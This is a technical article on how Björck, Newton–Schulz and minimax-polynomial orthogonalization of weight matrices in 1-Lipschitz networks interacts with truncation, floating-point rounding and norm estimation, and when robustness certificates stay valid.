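# Approximate orthogonalization in 1-Lipschitz networks and the validity of robustness certificates

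## What a robustness certificate assumes about the weights

A robustness certificate guarantees that no change to a given input smaller than a stated distance, the certified radius, can alter the class a classifier predicts. Interest in such guarantees grew out of adversarial examples, inputs that differ imperceptibly from ordinary ones but that a trained neural network misclassifies. Many early defences stopped known attacks but failed against better ones. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026), a tutorial on ten years of this work, compares methods that offer a guarantee instead. Formal verification uses a solver to check the network, and complete verification is NP-complete for networks with the common ReLU activation. Randomized smoothing takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input, and its guarantee is only probabilistic. Lipschitz-bounded networks give a deterministic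 certificate from a single run of the network.

A robustness certificate is quick to compute when designers know in advance how much the network can amplify a change in its input. They usually ensure this by making every weight matrix orthogonal, so that no layer amplifies a change. The certificate's proof assumes that these matrices are exactly orthogonal. But an algorithm computes the deployed weights in finitely many steps of rounded arithmetic, so the proof may not apply to them.

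### Stretching, singular values and the Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L such that ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′, where ‖·‖ is the Euclidean (ℓ2) norm. A function is 1-Lipschitz if its constant is at most 1, which means that two outputs are never further apart than the inputs that produced them.

A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a bias. The bias cancels when one output is subtracted from another, so the distance between outputs depends only on W and the inputs. For example, if W has rows (0.66, −0.72) and (0.88, 0.54), it sends the unit vector (1, 0) to (0.66, 0.88), which has length 1.1, and the unit vector (0, 1) to (−0.72, 0.54), which has length 0.9. Every other unit vector is sent to a vector whose length is between 0.9 and 1.1, inclusive. These two numbers are the singular values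 of W, the factors by which it stretches space along its principal directions. The largest singular value is the spectral norm, ‖W‖, which equals the layer's Lipschitz constant. Here it is greater than 1 even though all four entries of W are smaller than 1 in absolute value.

An orthogonal matrix satisfies WᵀW = I, where Wᵀ is W with rows and columns exchanged and I is the identity matrix, so all its singular values equal 1. In the example, WᵀW has 1.21 and 0.81 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the orthogonality residual WᵀW − I has diagonal entries 0.21 and −0.19. Resetting both singular values to 1 gives the rotation matrix with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). This matrix is the polar factor of W, the orthogonal matrix closest to W.

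Most layers have different numbers of inputs and outputs, so their weight matrices are rectangular and can have orthonormal columns or orthonormal rows, but not both. Either property makes the matrix 1-Lipschitz. According to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a matrix with orthonormal columns preserves every length, while one with orthonormal rows maps some directions to zero and never increases a length.

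### From a margin to a radius

The classifier computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest. Its margin is the gap between that score and the best of the others. Suppose the input moves from x to x + δ. The vector of scores changes by some vector Δ, and the Lipschitz constant limits its length to L‖δ‖. For the prediction to flip, the winning score and a rival score have to meet, so the change must close the whole margin. A vector of given length does this most efficiently by splitting evenly, lowering the winner by ‖Δ‖/√2 and raising the rival by the same amount, which closes the gap by √2‖Δ‖. (That nothing does better is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.) The gap therefore shrinks by at most √2·L·‖δ‖, and the predicted class cannot change while

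‖δ‖ < margin / (√2 · L).

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) used this radius to certify large networks. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) proved a version for every ℓp norm, with 2^((p−1)/p) in place of √2. If a two-class network has a single score f(x), whose sign gives the class, the radius is |f(x)|/L, with no √2.

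Tsuzuku and colleagues also gave a finer variant, in which L covers only the layers before the last. The distance between the two rows of the last weight matrix that produce the competing scores then replaces the factor √2. If those rows are orthonormal, they lie √2 apart, and the variant reduces to the first formula.

A certificate is a claim that a prediction is stable, but a stable prediction can still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are both classified correctly and certified at a fixed radius.

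The L in the formula need not be the exact constant. Any upper bound will do, because an overestimate only shrinks the radius. This matters in practice, since computing the exact constant of a network is NP-hard, as Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2022), in *Pay attention to your loss*, point out. An upper bound is easy to get from the layers. If one function multiplies distances by at most L₁ and the next by at most L₂, the two in sequence multiply them by at most L₁L₂. ReLU and most other common activations have constant 1, so for a plain stack of K layers

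L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_K‖.

The product can be a very loose bound. In a network trained without any Lipschitz control, Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that their layer-by-layer bound was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find. A certificate from such a bound is valid but nearly useless, because the radius it guarantees is so small.

### Why designers want every singular value at 1

Fixing the Lipschitz constant at 1 does not by itself restrict which decisions a classifier can make. Béthune and colleagues observe that dividing all of a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant L makes the network 1-Lipschitz without changing any decision. The margins shrink by the same factor, so the certified radius stays the same. The radius is smaller than it could be when the product bound overestimates the network's actual sensitivity to changes in its input.

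Slack arises when a layer's singular values differ. The product bound multiplies the layers' maximum stretches as if they occurred in the same direction, but they rarely do. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the slack comes from shrinkage. If ten layers each multiply the difference between two images by 0.9, only 35% of it reaches the scores. This makes the margin smaller, but the certifier still divides it by √2 times the Lipschitz bound of 1. If all its singular values are 1, a square layer preserves the length of every difference.

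Gradients also shrink during training because they travel backwards through the same matrices, an effect Li and colleagues call gradient norm attenuation. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) proved that requiring orthogonality does not rule out the most desirable functions. If a network has a single output, weight matrices of norm at most 1, and slope exactly 1 almost everywhere, each matrix can be replaced by one whose singular values all equal 1 without changing the function. The activation must also preserve length, which ReLU does not do because it sets negative values to zero. Anil and colleagues proposed GroupSort, which only sorts values within small groups and is called MaxMin when the groups have two values. According to *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025), combining orthogonal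 layers with MaxMin makes the product bound tight.

Spectral normalization, an alternative that takes less computation, divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value and lets training determine the others. They could all be 1, but Anil and colleagues found that they rarely are. They compared spectral normalization with orthogonal weights on a task where every 1-Lipschitz network gives a lower bound on a distance between two sets of images, so a higher bound means a more capable network. With MaxMin activations and handwritten digits, the bound was 1.36 with spectral normalization and 2.16 with orthogonal weights. The object detector *LipSSD* (2026) keeps all its singular values near 1 for the same reason.

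### What the proof actually uses

The proof of the certificate uses none of this. It uses only the bound ‖Δ‖ ≤ L‖δ‖, so L = 1 is valid whenever every layer has spectral norm at most 1. Orthogonal matrices are a small part of the matrices that meet this condition, and *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) treats the wider class, with ‖Wx‖ ≤ ‖x‖, as a relaxation that other 1-Lipschitz layers use.

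Being close to orthogonal doesn't imply having norm at most 1, or vice versa. The matrix 0.5·I meets the norm bound a certificate needs, even though it is far from orthogonal, with −0.75 along the diagonal of its residual. The matrix 1.01·I violates the bound with a residual of only 0.02. The literature sometimes conflates the two properties. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes Parseval networks, an early method that adds a penalty on the size of the residual to the training objective, as "ensuring" a spectral norm of at most 1, but a penalty ensures this only if training drives it to zero. Brau and colleagues more carefully note that only a few steps are practical after each weight update, so the weights end up close to orthogonal and the strict constraint is lost.

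Suppose a certifier assumes that a layer's largest singular value is 1. If the true value is 0.99, the certified radius is about one per cent smaller than it could have been. If it is 1.01, the premise of the proof is false, and a certificate may be false too. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) calls a certifier sound if it never certifies an input that is not robust. A certifier can stay sound however far the singular values fall below 1, but even a small unnoticed excess above 1 invalidates the proof of soundness.

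A common test radius for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, is 36/255, or 0.141, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Suppose an image has margin 0.21. With L = 1, its radius is 0.21/√2 = 0.148, and the certifier accepts it. The certifier should reject the image if the true Lipschitz constant is above 1.052. At 1.10, for example, the radius is 0.135.

A wrongly issued certificate can be true or false, as two small linear classifiers show. The first computes two scores using the rotation from the earlier example multiplied by 1.1. For an input with margin 0.21, its decision boundary is 0.135 away, so a certificate for 0.141 is false. The second uses the original matrix, with singular values 1.1 and 0.9. Its spectral norm is the same, but the gap between the two scores depends mostly on the direction that the matrix shrinks. The boundary is therefore 0.164 away, and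 the same certificate happens to be true. So an attack that finds no counterexample does not show that the norm was at most 1.

### Four places where the proof and the program part

The proof concerns real numbers and matrices of known norm. The program departs from it at four points.

1. The orthogonalization stops early. Designers usually compute an orthogonal matrix with an iteration, such as Björck's, or with an infinite series, and either one is exact only in the limit. Anil and colleagues ran two or three iterations per pass during training and raised this to 15 or more at the end. The error left over, the truncation error, would be there even on a computer with perfect arithmetic.

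2. The arithmetic of the orthogonalization rounds. Running more steps does not remove this error, and storing the finished matrix in a shorter number format adds to it. Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025), in *Orthogonium*, a software library of orthogonal layers, label two of their convolution layers "exact" and test singular values to tolerances between 0.0001 and 0.005. At the loose end, a tolerance on both sides of 1 would admit a norm of 1.005.

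3. The certifier estimates the norm instead of bounding it. Power iteration, the usual method, approaches the spectral norm from below. Stopped early it returns too small a number, and because the certificate divides by L, too small a number inflates the radius. Other methods approach from above.

4. The network itself runs in rounded arithmetic. Rounding turns a smooth line into a staircase, and two inputs on either side of a step can be as close as the number format allows while their outputs differ by the full height of the step. As Murray points out, the network that actually runs is then not a Lipschitz function at all. No improvement to the weights cures this, and the certificate needs a separate allowance for it.

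The product rule multiplies the layers' norms, so any excess over 1 compounds from layer to layer. In *Balancing Inexactness in Mixed Precision Matrix Computations*, Carson (2026) complains that people in scientific computing almost always study approximation error and rounding error in isolation, and frequently ignore the rounding error. The same complaint applies here.

### How coarse the number formats are

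A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a fixed number of significant binary digits. The hardware rounds the result of each addition, multiplication or division to a number the format can hold. Unless the result is too large or too small for the format, the computed value equals the exact one times (1 + d), where |d| is at most u, the unit roundoff. With p significant binary digits and rounding to the nearest number, u = 2⁻ᵖ.

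| Format | Bits in total | Significant binary digits | Unit roundoff u | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float64 | 64 | 53 | 2⁻⁵³ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| float32 | 32 | 24 | 2⁻²⁴ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| TF32 | 19 | 11 | 2⁻¹¹ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| float16 | 16 | 11 | 2⁻¹¹ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| bfloat16 | 16 | 8 | 2⁻⁸ | 3.9 × 10⁻³ |

TF32 and bfloat16 have the same exponent range as float32 but fewer digits. Float16 has more digits than bfloat16 but a much narrower range. The short formats are popular because they are fast. Carson lists peak rates on NVIDIA's H100 processor of 67 trillion operations per second in float64 and 1,979 trillion in float16 or bfloat16. Programs also mix formats. *Mixed-Precision Communication-Avoiding SGD for Generalized Linear Models on GPUs* (2026) describes the dominant arrangement as inputs in a short format, with sums accumulated at higher precision.

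Even storing an orthogonal matrix can push its norm above 1, because its entries are rounded. The rotation matrix with entries 0.6 and 0.8 is orthogonal, but no binary floating-point format can represent either number exactly. In bfloat16 both round up, to 0.6016 and 0.8008, and the stored matrix stretches every vector by a factor of 1.0016. Both also round up in float32, where the factor exceeds 1 by about 2 × 10⁻⁸. In float16 one entry rounds up and the other down, and the stored matrix shrinks every vector by about 0.01%.

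## Orthogonalizing a weight matrix with Björck and Newton–Schulz iterations

A weight matrix does not stay orthogonal as training updates it, so designers need a fast, differentiable way to orthogonalize it again. One option is the singular value decomposition W = UΣVᵀ, where the diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values and U and V have orthonormal columns. The orthogonalized matrix is then the polar factor UVᵀ. But the decomposition is slow on graphics processors, and the derivatives of its factors become very large when two singular values nearly coincide. Designers therefore usually use an iteration that uses only matrix multiplication and addition.

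### Scale, iterate, stop

The procedure has three steps.

1. Scale. Divide the weight matrix by an estimate of its spectral norm, or by some number known to be larger. Call the result A.
2. Iterate. Replace A with A(I + ½(I − AᵀA)), which is the same as (3A − AAᵀA)/2.
3. Stop after a fixed number of rounds, or when A hardly changes any more. The last A is the layer's weight matrix.

DEEL, a French research project that maintains several libraries of 1-Lipschitz layers, explains that the scaling reduces the largest singular value to 1 and the iteration then increases the others to 1.

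The method is much older than its use in neural networks. Zdislav Kovarik published iterations of this kind in 1970, and Åke Björck and Clazett Bowie described a family of them in 1971. Numerical analysts call the version in step 2 the cubic Newton–Schulz iteration, and most machine-learning papers call it Björck orthonormalization.

Anil and colleagues brought the Björck iteration into certified networks. Their design stores unconstrained parameters, and each forward pass runs the iteration on them and uses the result as the weight matrix. Training differentiates through all the rounds. Once training ends, the designer runs the iteration a last time and keeps only its output, so orthogonalization adds no computation when the network is in use. Because the deployed weights come from that last run, poor convergence during training affects how well the network learns but not whether its certificates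 are true.

### One singular value at a time

Substituting A = UΣVᵀ into the update shows what it does. Since VᵀV = I and UᵀU = I, the product AAᵀA equals UΣ³Vᵀ, and the new matrix is

U · (3Σ − Σ³)/2 · Vᵀ.

One step leaves the singular vectors in U and V unchanged and maps each singular value s to f(s) = (3s − s³)/2, independently of the others. We can therefore analyse the iteration on a matrix of any size by studying this one cubic.

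The previous section used a matrix with singular values 1.1 and 0.9. One round takes them to 0.9845 and 0.9855, and a second takes both to about 0.9997. The value that started too high has landed below 1, as the following identity requires:

1 − f(s) = (2 − 3s + s³)/2 = (1 − s)²(2 + s)/2.

The factor (1 − s)² gives quadratic convergence. If s is within a small distance e of 1, the next value is within about 1.5e² of 1, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles each round. The factor is also never negative, so for s ≥ 0 the right-hand side is never negative and f(s) never exceeds 1.

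### Why stopping early leaves the certificate valid

A large enough s could still do harm by making f(s) very negative, since the new singular value is the absolute value of f(s). A companion identity settles how large is too large:

1 + f(s) = (1 + s)²(2 − s)/2.

This is non-negative as long as s ≤ 2, so f(s) lies between −1 and 1 for every s between 0 and 2. In exact arithmetic, one round applied to any matrix of norm at most 2 gives a matrix of norm at most 1, and the norm stays at most 1 in further rounds.

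The orthogonality residual leads to the same conclusion. If E = AᵀA − I before a round, the residual afterwards is −E²(3I − E)/4. When the norm of A is at most 2, no eigenvalue of E exceeds 3, so the new residual has no positive eigenvalue. After the first round, truncation error can therefore leave singular values below 1 but not above it.

Stopping after one or three iterations therefore gives a layer that shrinks vectors in some directions, which reduces the margin. The inequality behind the certificate still holds with L = 1, however many such layers the network has.

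Convergence to the polar factor is a stricter requirement because f(s) = s(3 − s²)/2 must stay positive, which holds only for s below √3, about 1.73. At exactly √3, the value drops to zero and stays there. Between √3 and 2, it changes sign. For example, 1.9 goes to −0.58 and then converges to −1. The limit is still an orthogonal matrix, but with that direction reversed, so it is not the closest orthogonal matrix to the original. This does not affect the certificate, which depends only on the matrix the network ends up with. Above √5, about 2.24, the iteration diverges.

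Anil and colleagues state a narrower condition, ‖WᵀW − I‖ < 1, which is sufficient but not necessary. It allows only singular values below √2 and correctly excludes zero, as the next examples show.

The one-sided error comes from the cubic iteration, not from orthogonalization in general. The cubic is derived from Newton's iteration for the polar factor, which replaces each singular value s with (s + 1/s)/2. This average is never below 1, so Newton's method approaches 1 from above, and stopping it early would leave a norm greater than 1. Newton's method also needs a matrix inverse. Schulz's method approximates the inverse by multiplication, and one round of it, started from s, gives 2s − s³ in place of 1/s. Averaging s with 2s − s³ gives the cubic, (3s − s³)/2. The substitution was meant to avoid inverting matrices, but it also happens to make the singular values approach 1 from below, which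 keeps a certificate valid.

### How many rounds small singular values take

Convergence becomes quadratic only once a singular value is near 1. When the value is far below 1, the cubic term is negligible and each round multiplies the value by about 1.5. Starting from 0.1, the successive values are 0.150, 0.223, 0.328, 0.475, 0.659, 0.845, 0.966, 0.998 and 0.999996. It therefore takes nine rounds to pass 0.99999, most of which are spent bringing the value near 1.

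A singular value that starts at 0.001 takes longer to converge. It is only 0.129 after 12 iterations, 0.933 after 18, and 0.99994 after 20. After 21, it is within 10⁻⁸ of 1.

A singular value of zero stays at zero because f(0) = 0, so the layer erases one direction of its input however many iterations it runs. Only training can fix this, by changing the stored parameters.

These starting points are realistic. In a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of independent random numbers, the smallest singular value is typically a few thousand times smaller than the largest. After scaling and twelve rounds, it is usually still below 0.1.

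More rounds take longer, and training has to run them at every update. Anil and colleagues timed the iteration on a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix at 0.059 seconds for three rounds and 0.21 seconds for ten. They also tried a version that computes the orthogonal matrix's product with the layer's input without building the matrix itself. Three rounds of this version took 0.0011 seconds, but ten took 2.88 seconds because the number of products triples with each round.

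Running two or three rounds in training and many more at the end, as they did, is a compromise, because the network that the designer evaluates differs somewhat from the one that gradient descent adjusted. A singular value that starts at 0.1 reaches 0.33 after three rounds and 1 after fifteen. Anil and colleagues raise the count towards the end of training, while the weights can still adapt, and report no loss of performance in classification. The technical appendix of the benchmark paper *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (2024) describes 3 rounds in training and 15 for inference as common practice.

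### What to divide by

Scaling must bring the matrix's spectral norm into the range where the iteration converges, without making the singular values so small that they take too many iterations to approach 1. The safest simple choice is to divide by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it is never smaller than the largest singular value, and dividing by it makes the spectral norm at most 1.

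Dividing by the Frobenius norm adds iterations even when the matrix is already orthogonal. A 1,000 × 1,000 orthogonal matrix has 1,000 singular values equal to 1, so its Frobenius norm is √1000, about 31.6. Dividing by that norm shrinks every singular value to 0.032, and the iteration needs 12 rounds to bring them back to 0.999999.

Anil and colleagues list other upper bounds that are quick to compute, based on the largest entry or on the largest sum of absolute values along a row or column. These can be worse. For the 1,000 × 1,000 identity matrix, the bound from the largest entry is 1,000, so dividing by it shrinks every singular value to 0.001, and the iteration needs about twenty steps to bring them back to 1.

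Dividing a weight matrix by its spectral norm scales the singular values up as far as possible without any exceeding 1. Anil and colleagues recommend this for faster convergence. But power iteration underestimates the spectral norm if it stops early, and the scaled matrix then has a spectral norm above 1.

Underestimating the spectral norm hardly matters before a first-order Björck round. If the estimate is 5% too low, the scaled norm is 1/0.95, or 1.053, and one round brings that singular value to 0.996. The iteration converges to the wrong orthogonal matrix only if the estimate falls below 1/√3 (about 58%) of the true norm, and the norm after one round exceeds 1 only if the estimate falls below half. Spectral normalization without Björck rounds doesn't correct the error, so the same 5% underestimate leaves the deployed layer with norm 1.053.

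A factor of two is a wide margin, but a few rounds of power iteration from a random starting vector do not guarantee it for every matrix, whereas the Frobenius norm does. A designer could therefore use the power-iteration estimate during training, when speed matters, and the Frobenius norm for the final orthogonalization. This would add about a dozen iterations per layer, once.

Both Anil and colleagues and Li and colleagues justify scaling W on the grounds that the iteration is scale-invariant, meaning that αW and W give the same result. This is true of the limit, as Li and colleagues say, but the output after only three iterations depends considerably on the number W is divided by.

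### Higher orders

The cubic is the simplest member of Björck and Bowie's family. Write Q = I − AᵀA. The polar factor of A is A(AᵀA)^(−1/2), or A(I − Q)^(−1/2), and the inverse square root has the power series

(I − Q)^(−1/2) = I + ½Q + ⅜Q² + (5/16)Q³ + …

The method of order p keeps the terms up to Qᵖ, multiplies A by the result, and repeats. A higher-order method brings A closer to orthogonal in each round but needs more matrix multiplications.

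They do not all err on the same side. The order-p method sends s to gₚ(s) = s(1 + c₁q + … + cₚqᵖ), where q = 1 − s² and the c's are the coefficients of the series, with c₀ = 1. Differentiate with respect to s and collect powers of q. For each k below p, the coefficient of qᵏ comes to (2k + 1)cₖ − 2(k + 1)cₖ₊₁. That is zero, because successive coefficients of this series satisfy exactly that relation. Only the last power survives:

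gₚ′(s) = (2p + 1)·cₚ·(1 − s²)ᵖ.

If p is odd, the slope is positive below 1 and negative above it, so the curve peaks at 1 and no starting value can produce a result above 1. If p is even, the slope is zero at 1 and positive on either side, so a singular value above 1 stays above 1.

The second-order map, (15s − 10s³ + 3s⁵)/8, takes singular values of 0.9 and 1.1 to 0.9977 and 1.0027, both closer to 1 than the cubic's results. But if the spectral norm is underestimated, the map would leave the layer slightly expansive, and the iteration diverges for singular values above √(7/3), about 1.53. An even order is safe only if the scaled norm is at most 1.

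Li and colleagues use the first-order iteration in all their experiments, and the DEEL libraries implement only that one. Some designers have also tuned the coefficients for faster convergence, which gives up the one-sidedness in another way (see the next section).

### Shorter steps and the Parseval penalty

The libraries write the first-order update with an adjustable step size β:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

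With β = 0.5 this is the cubic. DEEL's TensorFlow library, deel-lip, allows any β above 0 and up to 0.5, and the choice affects how quickly singular values converge to 1. The map on singular values is s + βs(1 − s²), whose slope at s = 1 is 1 − 2β. At β = 0.5 the slope is zero. At β = 0.25 it is one half, so each iteration roughly halves a small deviation from 1 without changing its sign. A singular value of 1.1 goes to 1.042, then 1.020, and approaches 1 from above.

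Only β = 0.5 therefore guarantees that one round reduces a norm of up to 2 to at most 1. With a smaller β, a norm that starts at or below 1 stays at or below 1, but a norm that starts slightly above 1 remains above 1 in exact arithmetic, however many rounds follow. An older version of DEEL's deel-lip used β = 0.25 by default, with three rounds of power iteration followed by 15 Björck rounds. Those 15 rounds shrink a small initial excess over 1 by a factor of about 30,000 but do not eliminate it.

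The current code divides by the estimated norm plus a small tolerance. According to the code comment, this keeps the norm strictly below 1 and Björck's algorithm stable "even when beta=0.5". In exact arithmetic, the tolerance matters least at β = 0.5. It matters more at smaller values of β, or when a user switches off the Björck rounds. Even then, it works only if the power iteration estimate is within the tolerance of the true norm.

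Parseval networks, which Moustapha Cisse and colleagues proposed in 2017, take one Björck step with a very small β after each ordinary training update. The step comes from a penalty on the residual, (β/4)‖WᵀW − I‖² with the Frobenius norm, whose gradient is βW(WᵀW − I). Subtracting this gradient from W gives (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW, which is the update above. Anil and colleagues, who point out the connection, write the penalty with β/2, which would double the step.

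The difference is the step size β, for which Anil and colleagues give 0.0003 as a common choice. When a singular value is near 1, each step removes only 0.06% of the remaining error, so halving the error takes more than 1,100 steps. Meanwhile, the training objective keeps moving the weights in other directions.

Suppose the objective raises one of a layer's singular values, s, by 0.0001 per update. The penalty reduces s by βs(s² − 1), and the two balance where s(s² − 1) = 1/3, which is at s = 1.14. Ten such layers have a product bound of 3.6. Whether a real network reaches this point depends on its gradients, which the method does not limit. Anil and colleagues saw weights far from orthonormal in their digit-classification experiments, though the penalty still had a useful regularizing effect. A certificate that assumes L = 1 for a network trained this way is therefore unproven. The designer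 must either bound the norms after training or run the full iteration on the finished weights, which changes the network.

### Settings in the papers and libraries

The table lists published settings, all of which use the first-order update. The last column, calculated in exact arithmetic, gives the smallest starting singular value, after the matrix is scaled to norm 1, that the iterations bring to within 0.0001 of 1.

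| Setting | Rounds | β | Scaling | Smallest start that converges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues, training | 2–3 | 0.5 | norm bound or spectral norm | 0.93 for 2 rounds, 0.77 for 3 |
| Anil and colleagues, end of training | 15 or more | 0.5 | the same | 0.0074 |
| Li and colleagues | 20 | 0.5 | 10 power iterations | 0.00097 |
| deel-lip, older version | 15 | 0.25 | 3 power iterations | 0.51 |
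| deel-torchlip | 15 | 0.5 | power iteration | 0.0074 |
| Orthogonium, default | 12 | 0.5 | power iteration | 0.025 |
| Orthogonium, tests | 25 | 0.5 | 4 power iterations | 0.00013 |

The two rows with 15 rounds and different β show that the shorter step slows convergence. A singular value that starts at 0.1 reaches 0.979 after 15 rounds at β = 0.25, but passes that value by the eighth round at β = 0.5. DEEL made β = 0.5 the default in deel-torchlip, its PyTorch library.

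For Orthogonium, Boissin and colleagues describe 12 to 25 rounds as enough in practice. They reduce the work of scaling by reusing the estimated top singular vector from one training update to the next. The source code in DEEL's *reparametrizers* defaults to 12 rounds and has a separate 25-round setting, with the stated purpose of passing the tests at a tolerance of 0.0001. Users of the default may therefore get a less converged matrix than the one tested. Unconverged singular values lie below 1, so the matrix remains 1-Lipschitz, but a designer who relies on orthogonality to keep margins large should check the exported weights.

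The same source offers a memory-saving mode that runs 12 rounds without recording them for differentiation, then runs and records a thirteenth. The weights are as orthogonal as before, or slightly more so, but the gradient becomes approximate. DEEL warns of slower convergence in training and worse performance.

The current deel-lip code stops when the Frobenius norm of the change in one round falls below a tolerance, or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds. At β = 0.5, a round changes a singular value s by s(1 − s²)/2, which is close to zero both when s is near 1 and when s is near 0. DEEL's *Example and usage* for the PyTorch library uses a tolerance of 0.001. With that tolerance, if a matrix has one singular value of 0.001 and the rest are 1, the first round changes the matrix by only about 0.0005, and the loop stops with that singular value still close to 0. The spectral norm is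 still at most 1, so the certificate remains valid, but meeting the tolerance does not show that the matrix is orthogonal.

### Inside an orthogonal convolution

A convolution applies the same small set of weights, its kernel, at every position of an image. Orthogonalizing the kernel as if it were an ordinary matrix does not make the convolution orthogonal. Li and colleagues instead build the kernel from pieces that are each orthogonal, a method they call block convolution orthogonal parameterization (BCOP).

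With c channels, BCOP starts from a c × c orthogonal matrix and combines it with convolutions that each cover two neighbouring positions. Each convolution needs a projector P, a symmetric matrix that keeps half of the channel directions and erases the rest. The convolution applies P at one position and I − P at its neighbour, then adds the results. To compute P, the program runs Björck's iteration on a c × c/2 matrix to get a matrix R with orthonormal columns, then sets P = RRᵀ. A 3 × 3 kernel takes five orthogonalizations in all. On one graphics card, a training update of a seven-layer network took 0.138 seconds with BCOP and 0.041 seconds with ordinary convolutions.

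If the iteration stops early, R has singular values t slightly below 1, and P is no longer an exact projector, because some of its eigenvalues are t² instead of 1. Li and colleagues do not discuss this case, but the bound still holds. Along an eigenvector of P with eigenvalue p, the layer outputs p times the signal plus (1 − p) times the shifted signal. For p between 0 and 1, this is a weighted average of two signals with equal norm, so its norm is no larger than theirs. Every piece therefore has norm at most 1, and so does the assembled kernel.

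If t were above 1, however, the second weight would be negative, and the norm could reach 2t² − 1. An excess of 0.001 in R would become about 0.004 in the piece, and a 3 × 3 kernel has four such pieces. BCOP is thus more sensitive than a dense layer to an orthogonalization that errs upwards, so the first-order iteration's tendency to err downwards is even more valuable here.

### ONI and LOT: the same iteration in another form

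Two other methods compute the inverse square root in the formula for the polar factor directly. ONI, short for orthogonalization by Newton's iteration, uses (VVᵀ)^(−1/2)V for the weights of linear layers, where V is the unconstrained parameter matrix. LOT, layer-wise orthogonal training, uses the equivalent V(VᵀV)^(−1/2) for convolutions. The appendix of *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* gives LOT's procedure. It starts from Y = VᵀV and Z = I and repeats

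Y ← ½Y(3I − ZY), Z ← ½(3I − ZY)Z.

Z tends to the inverse square root and Y to the square root. The layer then uses VZ as its weight matrix. The appendix mistakenly has Y tending to the inverse square root.

In exact arithmetic, VZ after any number of rounds is the same matrix that Björck's first-order iteration would have produced from V, so the two have the same error. For each singular value s of V, the corresponding eigenvalue y of Y starts at s², and the eigenvalue z of Z starts at 1. Each round multiplies both by the same factor, so y = s²z throughout, and z becomes z(3 − s²z²)/2. The corresponding singular value of VZ is t = sz, which starts at s and becomes t(3 − t²)/2 after each round. This is the same cubic that Björck's first-order iteration applies to the singular values.

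All the earlier conclusions still hold. If V starts with norm at most 2, one or more rounds give a weight matrix of norm at most 1. Convergence to the polar factor requires a starting norm below √3, and a singular value of 0.1 still takes nine rounds. However, the equivalence depends on Y and Z staying exactly proportional, which rounded arithmetic does not guarantee.

LOT's iterations are slow because it works in Fourier space, where a convolution separates into one matrix for each spatial frequency, and it must orthogonalize all of them. Within the benchmark's two-hour training limit on CIFAR images, a medium-sized LOT network, with about 25 million parameters, completed 11 passes over the data, compared with 94 for BCOP. ONI avoids orthogonalizing a matrix for each frequency by unrolling the convolution's kernel into a single matrix, but the resulting bound on the convolution's norm is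 generally not tight.

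## Truncated polynomials and series that can push the norm above 1

The first-order Björck map, (3s − s³)/2, is the only odd cubic with value 1 and slope 0 at s = 1. Its slope at zero is 1.5, so small singular values grow slowly. An odd cubic with a larger slope at zero either exceeds 1 somewhere or lowers singular values that have already reached 1. Faster methods usually overshoot 1, so stopping them early can leave a layer with norm above 1.

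### Spreading the error on both sides of 1

Suppose all singular values of a matrix lie between a and b. The minimax polynomial of a given degree is the odd polynomial that minimizes the maximum distance from 1 on that interval, ε. By a theorem of Chebyshev, it reaches this distance at several points, alternately below and above 1, so its outputs fill the interval from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. The next round uses the minimax polynomial for that narrower interval.

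Grishina, Smirnov and Rakhuba (2026), in *Accelerating Newton-Schulz Iteration for Orthogonalization via Chebyshev-type Polynomials*, give the cubic explicitly. With m = a² + ab + b², it is

p(x) = 2(mx − x³) / (2(m/3)^(3/2) + ab(a + b)).

The polynomial p equals 1 − ε at both ends of the interval and 1 + ε at x = √(m/3). For singular values between 0.1 and 1, this gives p(x) = 3.963x − 3.571x³ and ε = 0.607. One round raises a singular value of 0.1 to 0.393, while the first-order Björck map raises it only to 0.150. However, the same round raises a singular value of 0.61 to 1.607. In the following rounds, ε falls to 0.307, 0.072, 0.0039 and 0.000012. Five rounds achieve roughly the same result as nine rounds of the first-order map.

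Grishina and colleagues prove that ε after each round is at most the square of its previous value, and that the ratio of the new ε to the old ε² tends to 3/4. The first-order map sends singular values within e of 1 to the range from 1 − 1.5e² to 1, and the minimax cubic sends them to 1 ± 0.75e². Near 1, the minimax cubic is approximately the first-order map shifted up by 0.75e². The minimax cubic's speed comes from the early rounds, and letting singular values go above 1 in the last round only halves the maximum error.

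On a 1,000 × 1,000 random matrix whose largest and smallest singular values were known, the classical iteration needed 60 matrix multiplications, the minimax cubics needed 26, and the quintics (degree-five polynomials) needed 24. With a guess for the smallest singular value that was far too low, the cubics needed 44 and the quintics 42.

Amsel, Persson and colleagues (2025), in *The Polar Express*, prove that no other sequence of the same number of odd polynomials of the same degree has a smaller worst-case error on the starting interval than this round-by-round choice. For singular values between ℓ and 1, T rounds of degree 2q + 1 leave an error of at most (1 − ℓ²) raised to the power (q + 1)^T, so cubics converge quadratically and quintics cubically. In a test with singular values spread from 10⁻⁶ to 1, the classical quintic made almost no progress for 17 rounds, while a correctly tuned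 Polar Express was very accurate after 11.

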